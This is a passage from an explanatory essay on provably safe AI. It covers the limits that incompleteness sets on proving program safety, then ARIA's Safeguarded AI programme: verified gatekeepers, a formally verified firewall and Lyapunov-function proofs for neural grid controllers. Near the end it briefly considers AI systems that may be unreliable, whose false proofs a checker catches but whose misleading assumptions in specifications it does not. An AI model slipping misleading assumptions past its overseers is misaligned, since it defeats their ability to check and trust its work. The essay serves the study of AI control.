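If ZFC, the system of axioms that mathematicians normally use, is consistent, it cannot prove the safety of every safe program with unlimited memory. Let S be a program that examines every possible proof in ZFC, one after another, and performs BAD if it finds a contradiction. S will never perform BAD, because there is no contradiction to find. But ZFC cannot prove this, because it would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

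The completeness theorem implies that there is a model of ZFC in which S does perform BAD, but only after a "number" of steps greater than every ordinary whole number. No real machine ever reaches such a step, so an AI has nothing to exploit. S has no flaw; the axioms of ZFC are just too weak to prove it safe. Adding the consistency of ZFC as a new axiom would make the proof easy, but it would also assume what was in doubt.

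The same gap appears with the DNA machine once the specification mentions people, even though the machine's computer is finite. Suppose a DNA sequence is harmless, but the axioms biologists have written down also have a model in which it is dangerous. Then no proof of its safety from those axioms exists. Again, this does not give an AI a way to hurt anybody. The biologists could run experiments and add the result as an axiom. They could then prove the sequence safe, but the proof would be only as reliable as the experiments.

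Omohundro's practical advice is sound even without the theorem. He advises engineers to design systems whose safety is easy to prove, as chip designers already do. He is also right that the lack of a proof is a reason for caution when an intelligent opponent is looking for weaknesses.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into the Safeguarded AI programme to develop these ideas. Dalrymple directed the programme, which in early 2024 aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to use that success to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Its three parts were mathematical tools, machine learning to train AI systems that could use them, and applications.

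In November 2025 ARIA abandoned the machine-learning part. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so general AI systems would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. He had been about to choose a team for the main phase of this work, and thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen none. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for it to the mathematical tools.

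Dalrymple also named a new leading candidate for a demonstration, a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control increasingly use the internet for messages they once sent over dedicated wires, which gives attackers a way in. The firewall would protect those connections. An American military research programme called HACMS had set a precedent. Its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a helicopter that carries a crew.

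Ammann, now the programme's director, set out the revised plan in its new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. Her second reason for the change is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to powerful AI, beginning with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027.

Most of the properties proposed for the first proofs are familiar from ordinary software. For example, a proof might show that a cryptographic library works correctly from end to end, that a compiler preserves the meaning of a program, or that several processors follow the rules for sharing memory. AI would reduce the work such proofs take and extend them to larger systems. Experts can agree on a specification for each property, as they can for deadlock, and none requires a theory of what is good for people.

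Later applications would bring in the physical world. One of Ammann's examples is a neural network that controls a power grid and has to keep it stable. A proof might use a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity V that is zero when the grid is in the desired state, positive otherwise, and always falling until the grid gets there. In outline, the verifier has to show that

V(next state) < V(current state)

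for every other state in the region where the grid operates. This resembles the shrinking quantity that proves a program will eventually finish. An AI can search for V by training a second network, and a simpler program can check the result. The theorem would cover the neural controller without explaining how it works, but it would need a correct model of the grid.

The kind of specification closest to friendliness is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Richens and colleagues similarly use a comparison with a default action. Both approaches leave people to define harm and decide what "doing nothing" means for a system already running a power grid. Ammann treats some of these choices as social questions, and one part of the programme funds research on how the people affected can decide which risks to accept. Her list of possible applications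 includes medical devices, vaccine supply chains and weather prediction, but not DNA synthesis or a general guarantee about how an AI treats people.

Ammann also accepts a version of Dickson's point about the machine on the bench, writing that people who receive a proof need good reason to believe it concerns the system in question. The programme still depends on AI systems being fairly well aligned already. She lists as open questions how much help developers can get from AI that may be unreliable, and whether they should assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof checker can catch an AI's false proofs, but it can't catch a misleading assumption in the world-models and specifications, which AI is also meant to help people write. A person would have to notice that kind of error.
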